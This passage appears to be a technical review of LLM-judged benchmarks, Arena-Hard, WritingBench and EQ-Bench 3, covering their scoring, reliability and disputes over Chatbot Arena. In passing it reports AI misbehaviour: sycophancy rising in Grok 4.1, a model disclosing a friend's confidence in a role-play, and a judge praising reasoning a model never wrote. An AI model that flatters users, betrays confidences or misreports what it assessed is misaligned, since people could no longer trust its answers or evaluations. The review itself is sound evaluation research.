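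For this reason they reported their own results without style control. But both models dropped by 7.9 points, so the gap between them stayed at 14.5 points. A before-and-after comparison depends on such a gap, so it should be reasonably reliable if one regression includes both versions of the model. Using the full set of published verdicts also helps. When Yorke did this with 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini scored 48.0%, close to the published 48.6%.

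### Trying to win with style

Li and colleagues tested the style correction by telling three models to write with as much detail as possible, as much markdown as possible, no markdown, or a chatty tone. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses.

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 70B: raw | Llama 3.1 70B: corrected | Gemini 1.5 Flash: raw | Gemini 1.5 Flash: corrected | GPT-3.5 Turbo: raw | GPT-3.5 Turbo: corrected |
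|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 23.1 | 33.2 |
| More detail | 53.5 | 39.8 | 80.0 | 71.2 | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| More markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 | 74.5 | 69.3 | 22.0 | 27.9 |
| No markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 18.0 | 30.4 |
| Chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 | 68.2 | 61.5 | 17.1 | 27.3 |

Asking Llama for more detail raised its raw score by nine points, but with style control, the detailed responses scored two points lower than its ordinary ones. None of the four instructions raised any model's style-controlled score, which supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that length and markdown can't be used to game it.

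The corrected scores still depend on style. Llama's raw score barely changed when it used more markdown, but its corrected score fell by almost seven points. Gemini's scores span 14 points after the correction, compared with 18 before it. Some of these responses may have been worse, since a chatty tone doesn't help with a programming problem. The correction may also penalize heavily formatted responses too much. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, so a training method that changes how much markdown a model uses could shift its corrected score by several points without changing its abilities.

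Like AlpacaEval's length correction, style control can remove credit for useful length, as in step-by-step reasoning. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this. Arena later added a sentiment correction to Chatbot Arena and noted that it has the same problem.

### Separability and agreement with confidence

A Spearman correlation doesn't reflect whether the differences between models are larger than the noise. Li and colleagues proposed three further measures, partly because developers often need to compare versions of a model from the same training run. These are separability, agreement with confidence, and a Brier score, which measures how accurately a test predicts the probability that one model is better than another.

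Separability is the percentage of model pairs whose scores have 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so if the intervals don't overlap for 166 of them, separability is 87.4%.

Agreement with confidence measures how closely a test's ranking of models matches a reference ranking, here Chatbot Arena's. Each pair of models scores 1 if both rankings clearly separate the two in the same order, −1 if they clearly separate them in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking doesn't clearly separate them. The measure is the average of these scores. With eight pairs in the same order, one in the opposite order and one not clearly separated, it would be 70%.

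In 2024, Li and colleagues calculated both measures for 20 of the top models on Chatbot Arena. They also included MT-Bench, an older test with 80 two-part questions.

| Measure | Arena-Hard 0.1 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

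The correlations are nearly the same for all three tests. MT-Bench puts the models in roughly the right order, but for more than three quarters of the pairs, the difference between the two models is within the noise. AlpacaEval comes fairly close to Arena-Hard on separability and agreement.

A judge with a consistent bias can separate models clearly, so high separability alone doesn't make a test valid. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, Arena-Hard's separability fell only to 83.7%, but its agreement with Chatbot Arena fell from 90.9% to 66.7%.

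The agreement figures also don't quite fit the published definition, which counts undecided pairs as 0. Agreement therefore can't exceed the share of pairs that both rankings separate. Chatbot Arena separated 85.8% of the pairs, yet Arena-Hard's reported agreement is 90.9%. Li and colleagues probably averaged only over the pairs that Chatbot Arena separated.

Li and colleagues give a higher number in the paper's abstract, where they write that Arena-Hard "achieves 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings". This is the agreement with confidence when they applied style control to both rankings and used only votes on difficult English prompts. The Spearman correlation in that comparison also happens to be 0.986. If the average covers only the pairs that Chatbot Arena separates, 98.6% means that Arena-Hard separated almost all of those pairs in the same order. The figure doesn't measure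 how often the judge agrees with people on individual responses, and it doesn't apply to version 2.0, which has different prompts, baselines and judges.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

All of these validation figures depend on Chatbot Arena's ranking being correct. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 paper by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities and research institutes, challenged that ranking. Neither side is neutral, because Cohere has its own models on the site, which the paper discloses, and the researchers who created Arena-Hard also helped create Chatbot Arena.

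The paper mainly criticizes private testing. By its count, Meta tested 27 unreleased versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, because some versions will score above their true strength. In the paper's simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions raised the expected score by about 50 points.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that its rules on testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions. It estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks toward zero as new votes come in. Part of the disagreement is about whether to count the gain from finding a better model. The simulation gave the versions different true strengths, so some of its 50 points come from that gain, which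 isn't an error in the ranking.

The critics also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena answered that the confidence intervals overlap, and the paper confirms this. The result is a good reason not to read much into small differences in rank, but it isn't evidence of bias.

Errors of 10 or 20 points could swap neighbouring models, but they would rarely reverse a pair that Chatbot Arena clearly separates. Agreement with confidence gives little weight to close pairs, so these complaints don't weaken the 2024 validation of Arena-Hard much. They matter more when someone uses the ranking to compare two similar models.

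A more basic problem is that the people whose preferences the site records are disproportionately software developers, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In a published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention Star Trek and none mention Chaucer. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, but Arena-Hard 0.1 was validated only against votes on English prompts. The same votes also produce different rankings with and without style control, so researchers have to choose which ranking to treat as the truth.

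In the paper's most important experiment for Arena-Hard users, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples from Chatbot Arena. They measured each copy's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on the Arena-Hard prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard prompts | MMLU |
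|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The critics took this as a sign that developers with access to the site's data can fit their models to it. LMArena objected that the experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with no human votes, so it doesn't show that anyone can gain 112% on Chatbot Arena. That objection is fair, but the finding about Arena-Hard still holds.

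It is less clear that the gain reflected no real improvement. A short round of training on conversations wouldn't normally add much general knowledge, so the model could have got better at answering such requests even though its MMLU score stayed flat. A second set of difficult prompts from another source, or a panel of human raters, would have been a better check. *Style Outweighs Substance* gives some support to the sceptical reading, since it found that model judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

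Some of the gain could also come from test prompts in the model's training data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 7.3% of Chatbot Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month. Arena-Hard's 500 prompts also come from Chatbot Arena, so conversations collected there may include some of them. Before comparing a model's scores, researchers should search its training data for these prompts and report how much of the data came from Chatbot Arena.

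## Scoring writing with WritingBench

WritingBench, from Alibaba and two Chinese universities, covers the contracts, lesson plans, reports, stories and poems that people ask chat models to write. The judge scores each response separately, without comparing it to a baseline, using five criteria specific to that prompt.

### What the model has to write

The prompts fall into six domains and 100 subdomains.

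| Domain | Prompts | Examples of subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and business | 210 | Contract, market analysis, meeting minutes |
| Politics and law | 201 | Legal opinion, government speech, white paper |
| Literature and art | 183 | Poetry, screenplay, fan fiction |
| Academic and engineering | 167 | Abstract, literature review, patent |
| Advertising and marketing | 128 | Slogan, product description, travel guide |
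| Education | 111 | Lesson plan, coursework, parent-teacher meeting |

A subdomain has only ten prompts on average, so its score says little about a model.

Many prompts include source material, such as a company's financial statements or the text of a law, which makes some of them very long. More than half are under 1,000 tokens, but the average is about 1,700 and the longest has 19,361.

Of the 1,000 prompts, 442 include requirements for style (such as a tone that children can follow), 498 for format (such as a conference's template) and 222 for length (such as a 500-word summary).

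GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted WritingBench's prompts. Thirty paid annotators then collected the source material, and five experts rewrote unclear prompts and removed unrealistic ones. Arena-Hard, by contrast, takes its prompts from real users.

On 29 April 2025, Wu and colleagues cut WritingBench from 1,239 prompts in its first release to the current 1,000, and changed the criteria and the judge's instructions.

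### From five criteria to a score

Claude 3.7 wrote the criteria, following instructions to make them strict and to bring out subtle differences in quality. Each criterion has a name, a description and five score bands, from 1–2 for clearly deficient work to 9–10 for outstanding work. The criteria come with the prompts, so every model is scored on the same ones.

One prompt asks for the outline of a research paper on using a learning algorithm to control air conditioning and save energy in office buildings. One of its criteria is "Methodological Rigor". An outline that covers the standard methods but lacks detail about the algorithm's design scores 5 or 6. To score 9 or 10, it also needs comparisons with other methods and a plan for the statistical analysis, which the user never mentioned.

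The judge receives the prompt, the response and one criterion. It returns a whole-number score from 1 to 10 and a justification that refers to specific passages. The software averages the scores from five such calls, one for each criterion. The model's overall score is the average over all prompts.

Another prompt asks for four advertising lines for a pet grooming salon, in a warm and cheerful tone. Wu and colleagues print Gemini 1.5 Pro's response as an example of failing a length requirement. Its main slogan, "Pamper Your Pet, Delight Your Heart", has six words instead of the required 10 to 15, and the other three lines are also too short. The criteria and marks below are invented.

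| Criterion | Mark | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Word limits | 3 | All four lines are too short |
| Completeness | 9 | All four lines are there, with labels |
| Tone | 9 | Warm and cheerful throughout |
| Memorability | 7 | Good rhythm, but stock phrases |
| Professional care | 8 | Mentions expertise, but says little to owners |

The response breaks every word limit but still gets a good score of (3 + 9 + 9 + 7 + 8) / 5 = 7.2.

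The software also reports two scores for each type of requirement to make such failures visible. For length, the first score averages all five marks on every prompt that involves length, so this response would contribute 7.2. The second uses only the marks for criteria about length, so the same response would contribute 3.

The narrower score is much more sensitive to training that targets one skill. Suppose each of the 222 prompts involving length has one criterion about length, and training raises the score on that criterion from 3 to 9 for all of them. The length score would rise by six points, but the overall score would rise by less than 0.3.

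Separate Chinese and English scores are also useful to someone who needs only one of the languages. When Wu and colleagues trained the small Qwen model, its Chinese score rose from 5.5 to 7.7 and its English score from 5.8 to 7.2. The overall gain of 1.8 points overstates the improvement in English, which was 1.4 points.

### Running the test

The project supplies one script that collects the responses, one that sends them to the judge and one that averages the marks. The scoring command names the judge:

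`python evaluate_benchmark.py --evaluator claude --query_criteria_file benchmark_query/benchmark_all.jsonl --input_file responses/model.jsonl --output_file scores/model.jsonl`

The tested model may write up to 16,000 tokens per response at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. The judge runs at a temperature of 1.0, so its scores can change when it grades the same response again.

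The current release of WritingBench recommends Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, but the Inspect Evals version uses Claude 3.5 Haiku unless the user selects another model.

Even with the recommended judge, a new run may not reproduce a published score. The Inspect Evals developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both writer and judge on several sets of 200 prompts. They got 7.40, compared with 7.85 for the same model in the public ranking. Their scores were lower in all four domains they list, so the mix of domains is unlikely to explain the gap.

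The two numbers may come from different judges. The developers list Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge for both, but Wu and colleagues report 7.85 for this model with their own trained judge. A gap of 0.45 is large enough to obscure a training method's effect or be mistaken for one, so researchers should score the untrained model themselves instead of taking its number from the ranking.

### The critic model

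A full run takes 5,000 calls to the judge, because each of the 1,000 responses needs five marks. Every call repeats the prompt, which adds up to about 8.5 million tokens before counting the responses.

Wu and colleagues trained their own judge, which they call the critic, to avoid paying a company to score responses. It is a version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, small enough for researchers to run on their own hardware. Because they can run it themselves, it also can't become unavailable the way AlpacaEval's original judge did.

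Wu and colleagues trained the first critic on 50,000 examples, each containing a prompt, a criterion, a response, and a larger model's score and justification. For the current version of the paper, they used about 155,000 examples, with responses from about 40 models and scores from Claude 3.7.

A large general model can apply any criterion to any text, but the critic was trained to reproduce Claude's scores, using only WritingBench prompts and criteria. That training should help it score responses to these prompts, but gives little assurance about its scores on other writing tasks. The critic probably also learned some of Claude's preferences, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either model's scores are right.

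The critic's download page, AQuarterMile's *WritingBench-Critic-Model-Qwen-7B*, still describes the version with 50,000 examples. Researchers who download the critic there may therefore get scores on the older, more generous scale, which may not be comparable with the paper's current scores.

### Agreement with human readers

Wu and colleagues tested the first release's scoring on 300 prompts covering all 100 subdomains. For each prompt, they picked responses from two models at random. Five annotators with a background in linguistics chose the better response or declared a tie. The researchers then checked how often the automatic scores led to the same choice.

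The WritingBench paper also compared the per-prompt criteria with two fixed sets. One was the same for every prompt, and the other had separate criteria for each domain, designed by experts in that domain.

| Criteria | ChatGPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Critic as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every prompt | 69% | 65% | – |
| Separate for each domain | 40% | 59% | – |
| Written for each prompt | 79% | 87% | 83% |

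Per-prompt criteria helped, adding 10 points with ChatGPT and 22 with Claude. The experts' criteria did worst, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the variety of tasks within each domain. For example, a rule that suits a film script may not help in judging a greeting card.

With 300 prompts, a figure such as 83% has a margin of error of about four points, so the critic may be as good as Claude here. For the current release, Wu and colleagues report 84% for the critic and 67% and 58% for fixed criteria.

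Like the correlations with Chatbot Arena, these numbers come from comparing different models, so they probably overstate how well the judge would compare two versions of one model. The first version of the paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with each other, so it's hard to know how close 83% is to the best possible result.

### Using the scores to select training data

Wu and colleagues also cite their training of the small Qwen model as evidence for their scoring. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 24,000 training prompts, and DeepSeek-R1, a strong open model, answered them. The researchers then kept the half of the answers in each subdomain that the critic scored highest.

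Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same answers, and its score on the current release rose from 4.42 to 7.39. Both small models then scored above GPT-4o's 6.81.

However, selecting among the answers barely improved the models' scores. For the first release, Wu and colleagues also trained both models on all 24,000 answers and tested them on LongBench-Write, another writing test.

| Model | Training data | WritingBench, first release | LongBench-Write |
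|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 7.43 | 4.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | All answers | 8.46 | 4.69 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Best half | 8.49 | 4.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 6.35 | 3.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All answers | 8.45 | 4.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Best half | 8.49 | 4.65 |

Training on the full set accounts for 1.03 of Qwen's 1.06-point gain on WritingBench. The small models improved because they learned to write like DeepSeek-R1, which scored 8.55.

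The selected half worked as well as the full set, so the critic may have halved the training needed. But the experiment didn't test a random half, which might have done just as well. The result is therefore weak evidence that the critic recognises good writing.

It does reduce the worry that the models gained mainly because the critic had picked their training data. But the training prompts covered the same 100 subdomains as the test, and the same two models wrote the first drafts of both, so part of the gain could come from practice on very similar tasks. The gains on LongBench-Write suggest that the models also improved on other prompts.

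### Scores that crowd near the top

Strong models tend to get similar scores on an absolute scale. In the first release of WritingBench, ten of the twelve general-purpose models scored between 7.4 and 8.6. A score of 7–8 means a response is generally strong with minor shortcomings, which fits most of what a good chat model writes. The judge also has to use whole numbers, so a response can improve noticeably and still get the same 8.

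The current release spreads the models out more.

| Model | First release | Current release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.55 | 7.70 |
| Qwen-Max | 8.37 | 7.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.95 | 6.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.43 | 5.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.35 | 4.42 |

The gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama grew from 2.2 points to 3.3, so stricter scoring can spread the scores out. But the prompts, criteria, judge's instructions and critic all changed, and it's unclear which change had the most effect. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and the leading models of 2026 are likely to have scores that are higher but close together again.

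The same thing happened in *LLM Creative Story-Writing Benchmark*, for which Mazur had 34 models write 500 short stories each, with ten required elements per story, such as a character, an object and a setting. Six models graded every story from 0 to 10. By March 2025, 27 of the 34 models averaged between 7.0 and 8.6, and only 0.15 points separated the top four. Two graders sometimes gave a story 10 on every question, despite instructions to be strict.

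Mazur's project has since replaced the 0–10 scores with pairwise comparisons. The last ranking on the old scale dates from August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*. Epoch AI doesn't give the reason for the change, but a good one would be that scores crowd together, since a pairwise comparison can still rank two stories that would each score 8.

However, a model's pairwise rating can change even though its stories stay the same, whereas an absolute score at least has a fixed scale. Epoch AI stopped updating its data for this test because the new ratings depend on which other models are in the comparison.

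Which method is better depends on the purpose. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that absolute scores gave more reliable overall rankings than pairwise comparisons, but could underrate strong models that make rare, serious errors. Pairwise comparisons were good at finding such models, but needed more data when ties were frequent.

To compare a model before and after a change, a researcher can start with the standard marks, which show roughly how good each version is and on which criteria. If the two overall scores are close, a judge can also compare the two versions' responses to each prompt directly, as in Arena-Hard's creative-writing set.

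### Combining the marks

A plain average weights all five criteria equally. In the pet salon example, the word limits counted only as much as the memorability of the slogans, although a client with a fixed space on a sign might reject the whole response for exceeding the limits.

In *HoWToBench*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this problem with a Chinese writing test of 1,302 tasks. They argue that a judge that marks several aspects and then gives an overall mark combines them inconsistently, which they call "Negotiation Inconsistency". Even for the same prompt, the judge may average the marks on one run and let a single aspect dominate on the next.

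Their method, Tree-of-Writing, takes the final step away from the judge. It divides quality into content, format and overall impression, and splits the first two into narrower aspects such as coherence or paragraphing. For each prompt, a model sets the weights of these aspects before the scores are combined by a fixed formula:

score of a branch = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where the weights w add up to 1

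Each branch then counts in proportion to the number of aspects it contains. If the five criteria for the pet salon formed one branch, with a weight of 0.4 for the word limits and 0.15 for each of the others, the response would score 6.15 instead of 7.2.

Across ten models, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking. The weights are visible but may be wrong, because they come from a language model.

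The WritingBench judge scores individual criteria, which don't change between runs, and the software always averages those scores in the same way. Feng and colleagues list WritingBench among the tests with inconsistent overall marks, but that criticism doesn't fit it well because the judge never gives an overall mark. They also object that a plain average may not reflect overall quality, which does apply to WritingBench.

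The five marks may also be less independent than they seem. In Mazur's test, the marks for a story's literary quality and for its use of the required elements correlated at 0.949. Mazur takes this as a sign that the graders measure something real, but it could equally mean that a general impression of the story influences every mark. WritingBench's judge gives each mark in a separate call, so it can't copy its earlier marks, but it still reads the whole response each time.

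### What per-prompt criteria can fix

Criteria written for each prompt let the judge check details that a general list would miss, such as whether a legal opinion cites the clauses supplied with the request. The higher agreement with human readers suggests that this works. The criteria don't remove the judge's biases, including any toward long responses, and they can encourage length when the top score band requires extra content.

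They also don't make the judge good at counting. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is imprecise for complicated length requirements, such as separate word limits for each section, and suggest adding fixed rules. A short program that counts words would have caught all four errors in the pet salon response.

Repetition across responses is harder to catch. Mazur notes that grading stories one at a time misses plots and character types that a model reuses, and WritingBench has the same limitation. A model that learned to imitate one teacher could open hundreds of texts with the same kind of sentence without losing marks. To detect this, a researcher has to compare the model's responses with each other.

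## Scoring empathy with EQ-Bench 3

The first EQ-Bench gave models 60 questions about short dialogues written by GPT-4. For each question, the model rated from 0 to 10 how strongly a character would feel each of four emotions. The test used no judge, and a model scored higher the closer its ratings were to the test-maker's own. In *EQ-Bench*, Paech (2023) reported a correlation of 0.97 between these scores and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

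Paech took this as a sign that understanding emotions draws on the same abilities as broad intelligence. It could equally mean that the test measured general ability and little else. The models ranged from weak open ones to GPT-4, and most tests would rank such a mixed group in about the same order. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) adds that rating a character's emotions tests only perception. A model could do this well and still give hurtful or useless replies.

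EQ-Bench 3, from 2025, grades what the model writes in a difficult situation. That requires a judge, by default Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### The 45 scenarios

EQ-Bench publishes a full record for each model it ranks. Its *EQBench3 Report* on o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, lists 14 role-plays, 12 mediations and 19 analysis tasks. The mediations involve disputes over matters such as a school's smartphone ban or two siblings' shared room. In the analysis tasks, the model interprets a transcript of other people's behaviour.

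In one role-play, the model is an employee who suspects that a colleague has blamed them for thefts from the lunchroom. The employee has young children and can't afford to lose the job. In the second turn, a friend reveals that she has been covering the losses with her own money. In the third, a week after the likely thief has left the company, the boss demands a confession.

In each turn, the model has to write three sections:

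- its own honest thoughts and feelings (400 words)
- what the other person is thinking and feeling (300 words)
- what it says or does (300 words)

After the last turn, the model writes a self-debrief reviewing how it handled the situation. In EQ-Bench's report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model first speaks politely to the boss, then decides to go to the personnel department, and finally refuses to confess. In its debrief, it criticises the first conversation as too passive.

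The stated thoughts let the judge see whether a clumsy reply came from misreading the situation or from handling it badly. But the judge also gives the model credit for these thoughts, which users of a chat assistant would normally never see. In the role-plays, the model acts as a person with a problem of their own, which is a different task from comforting a user, so a training method could improve performance on one task but not the other.

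EQ-Bench 3 also uses prewritten lines for the other characters, so the story continues the same way whatever the model says. In another role-play, a friend describes violent fantasies about her boss. She later complains that the model sounds like a therapist and asks why it isn't on her side. Her complaint fits o4-mini's replies, which had suggested kickboxing and a letter to HR, but it would make little sense if the model had joined in with her joke.

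### The rubric score

For the rubric score, the judge reads the whole transcript, including the debrief, and marks it on 18 traits from 0 to 20. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got these marks for the lunchroom scenario:

| Trait | Mark |
|---|---|
| Emotional reasoning | 18 |
| Depth of insight | 17 |
| Demonstrated empathy | 16 |
| Message tailoring | 15 |
| Pragmatic emotional intelligence | 14 |
| Social dexterity | 13 |

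These six marks average 15.5, and multiplying by five gives 77.5, the scenario's score in the report. The other 12 marks, including warmth (15), moralising (10) and sycophancy (8), aren't needed to calculate this score. Over all 45 scenarios, the model scored 75.3.

The judge can miss things that a human reader would notice. In its last reply to the boss, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reveals that the friend has been covering the losses, even though she had told it this in confidence and could get into trouble. The judge's written analysis mentions weaknesses in assertiveness and strategy, but not the breach of confidence.

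In all three turns of the lunchroom scenario, o4-mini skipped both sections on thoughts and feelings and wrote only its replies. The judge still wrote that "their internal thoughts show deep self-awareness" and gave the scenario 87.5, ten points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet got for complete answers. The judge praised thoughts that o4-mini never wrote, unless the published transcript leaves out text that the judge saw.

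The rubric score also separates strong models poorly. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* reports scores of 83.4 for GPT-5.5, 77.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was also the judge, and 76.4 for Qwen3-32B, a far smaller model that the researchers trained for empathy. Most competent answers merit an average mark of 15 or 16 out of 20, much as WritingBench's judge gives most good texts a 7 or 8.

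### The Elo score

For the Elo score, the judge compares two models' transcripts of the same scenario. According to the EQ-Bench website, it considers eight dimensions:

- demonstrated empathy
- pragmatic emotional intelligence
- depth of insight
- social dexterity
- emotional reasoning
- appropriate validation or challenge
- message tailoring
- overall emotional intelligence

Before these comparisons, the software truncates the responses so that neither model gains from writing more. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard instead show the judge the full responses and correct for length afterwards. Truncation is simpler and doesn't depend on a regression, but a model loses credit for anything good after the cut. The rubric judge normally sees the full text, so if a training method makes responses longer and raises the rubric score but not the Elo score, length is a likely explanation.

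Comparing a new model with every other model on all 45 scenarios would be expensive, so the software first estimates the model's rank and then compares it mostly with models ranked nearby. For example, it compared o4-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet only twice, on a single scenario, but 90 times with each of several models of similar strength, such as DeepSeek-R1.

The 90 comparisons consist of two for each scenario, and the two often disagree. When o4-mini was compared with the April 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, the winner changed in 15 of the 26 role-plays and mediations. In 14 of those 15, o4-mini won the first comparison and lost the second. Random noise would produce changes in each direction about equally often, so the more likely cause is that the software swaps the two transcripts and the judge favours one position. Counting both results largely cancels this bias, but it leaves many scenarios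 with no clear winner.

The full results against ChatGPT-4o also show how much a single rating can hide.

| Type of scenario | o4-mini's wins | o4-mini's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Role-plays | 7 | 21 |
| Mediations | 10 | 14 |
| Analysis tasks | 26 | 12 |
| All | 43 | 47 |

The two models look almost equal overall, but o4-mini lost three quarters of the role-play comparisons and won two thirds of those on analysis. The rating also depends on how clear each win is, so it doesn't follow these counts exactly. A training method that only improved a model's analysis of other people's conversations could raise its Elo score without making it better to talk to. Researchers should therefore report scores for the three types of task separately.

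### TrueSkill or Bradley-Terry?

The website names the Bradley-Terry model as the source of the ratings, while the EQ-Bench repository names TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for matching players in online games. The two methods differ in the curve that turns the gap between two models' strengths into a probability. Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve, and TrueSkill uses the normal curve:

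P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here μ is a model's estimated strength and σ is the uncertainty of that estimate. β measures how much a competitor's performance varies between matches, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. With suitable scaling, the two curves are almost the same, so they would usually rank models alike. TrueSkill is probably the more exact description, since the repository contains the code that computes the ratings. The website may be using the better-known name for the general approach.

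The repository compares Mistral Medium 3, rated 1273, with Mistral Large, rated 1127. Each rating has a σ of 18.1, and the 95% intervals (1237 to 1308 and 1092 to 1163) are clearly separated. Mistral Medium 3's lead corresponds to a win rate of roughly 70%, but it was also the judge, so some of that lead could come from favoring its own responses.

Ratings on the public leaderboard are harder to convert into win rates because the site rescales them. Before rescaling, o4-mini is rated 1528.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1409.1, a gap of 119 points. After rescaling, their ratings are 1282.6 and 1062.8, a gap of 220. The Elo formula gives o4-mini an expected win rate of 67% with the first gap and 78% with the second. In the Mistral example, the raw and rescaled ratings are identical, so rescaling doesn't affect the win rate.

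A before-and-after comparison doesn't need the public leaderboard. The repository recommends running the test once for each version of the model, with the same results files and an option that leaves out all other models:

`python eqbench3.py --test-model my-model-after --judge-model anthropic/claude-3.7-sonnet --runs-file exp01_results.json --elo-results-file exp01_elo_results.json --ignore-canonical`

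After the second run, the software compares the two versions directly on every scenario. Ratings from such a run can't be compared with those on the website.

### Traits that don't count

The website displays coloured columns for traits such as Humanlike, Safety, Assertive, Warm, Compliant and Moralising. These numbers describe a model's manner and don't affect its Elo score. For several traits, it isn't obvious whether a higher number is better.

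They can still affect the result indirectly, because the judge reads the whole transcript and a warm tone may well make a reply seem more empathetic. If a model's warmth and Elo score both rise after training, reading some of the transcripts can help show whether its understanding has improved too.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is a particular concern. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) presents EQ-Bench 3 results as evidence of progress in the model's personality. xAI had trained the model for style, personality and helpfulness, using other models to grade its responses, and ran the test from the official repository with the standard judge. Both versions of Grok 4.1 ranked at the top, but The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that sycophancy on xAI's own measure rose from 0.07 in Grok 4 to 0.19 in one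 version and 0.23 in the other.

This doesn't prove that training for empathy caused the sycophancy, because xAI changed other things at the same time. EQ-Bench 3 is also meant to reward suitable challenges, not just validation. But its scenarios are about personal conflicts, and a model can handle those well and still give in to a user who insists on a false claim. A model that improves on EQ-Bench 3 should therefore be tested separately for sycophancy.

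### The same model under three judges

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* shows how strongly the rubric score depends on the judge. The researchers compared six ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for empathy. Two were versions of their own method, CARE, which writes a new rubric for each conversation turn and rewards the model for meeting it. Three judges then graded every model on EQ-Bench 3.

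| Training method | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 43.4 | 32.1 |
| KARDIA-R1 | 28.8 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| RLVER | 44.2 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| PERM | 49.1 | 47.1 | 34.9 |
| MICA | 51.5 | 51.9 | 35.1 |
| CARE, added to MICA | 57.5 | 58.8 | 37.6 |
| CARE, added to RLVER | 55.9 | 59.6 | 37.7 |

The judges rank the models in almost the same order, and only models with nearly equal scores change places. The size of the improvement, however, depends heavily on the judge. CARE with RLVER gains 13 points over the untrained model when DeepSeek is the judge, 16 with Gemini and less than 6 with GPT-5.5. A reported gain of 16 points on EQ-Bench 3 therefore means little without the judge's name.

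A smaller DeepSeek model supplied the rewards during CARE's training, so the trained models could have learned to produce responses that DeepSeek models in particular score highly. The larger gain with Gemini as the judge is evidence against that, but all three judges could still share a bias that people don't have.

### Can a judge recognise empathy?

Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, because what matters in an emotional conversation is how the other person feels. Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench* notes that only the participant knows what they felt and what kind of response they wanted. The characters in EQ-Bench 3 are fictional, so nobody can report whether a reply helped.

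Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected this information from real people in *AttuneBench*. Eleven adults in the US had 200 conversations with anonymous chat models on topics such as money, friends and politics. They marked their own emotions during each conversation and recorded, for each turn, what the model had done and what they would have liked it to do.

The participants then saw a second response, which the model had written after learning their preferences, and wrote their own ideal response. Finally, they compared all three. A model being tested reads the conversation turn by turn and predicts the participant's answers, including which responses they preferred.

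That last task is close to what a judge does in a pairwise comparison. The best of the 11 models, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on average ranked the responses in the opposite order to the participants' preferences, though the effect was close to zero for two of the five.

People who weren't part of the conversation also found this hard. In a pilot with seven of the conversations, three annotators got between 50.0% and 72.2% right. Some of what a person wants isn't in the text, so even a perfect reader would make mistakes. Giving the models each participant's psychological profile and mood before the conversation didn't improve most models' overall results.

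All 11 models predicted how participants would describe a response better than they predicted what participants had wanted, by 3.0 to 7.6 percentage points. This suggests that a judge can recognise visible signs of empathy, such as naming a feeling or asking a question, more reliably than it can tell whether the person wanted them. The models were also much worse at tracking the emotions of participants with a mental health diagnosis, averaging 0.202 compared with 0.310 for other participants.

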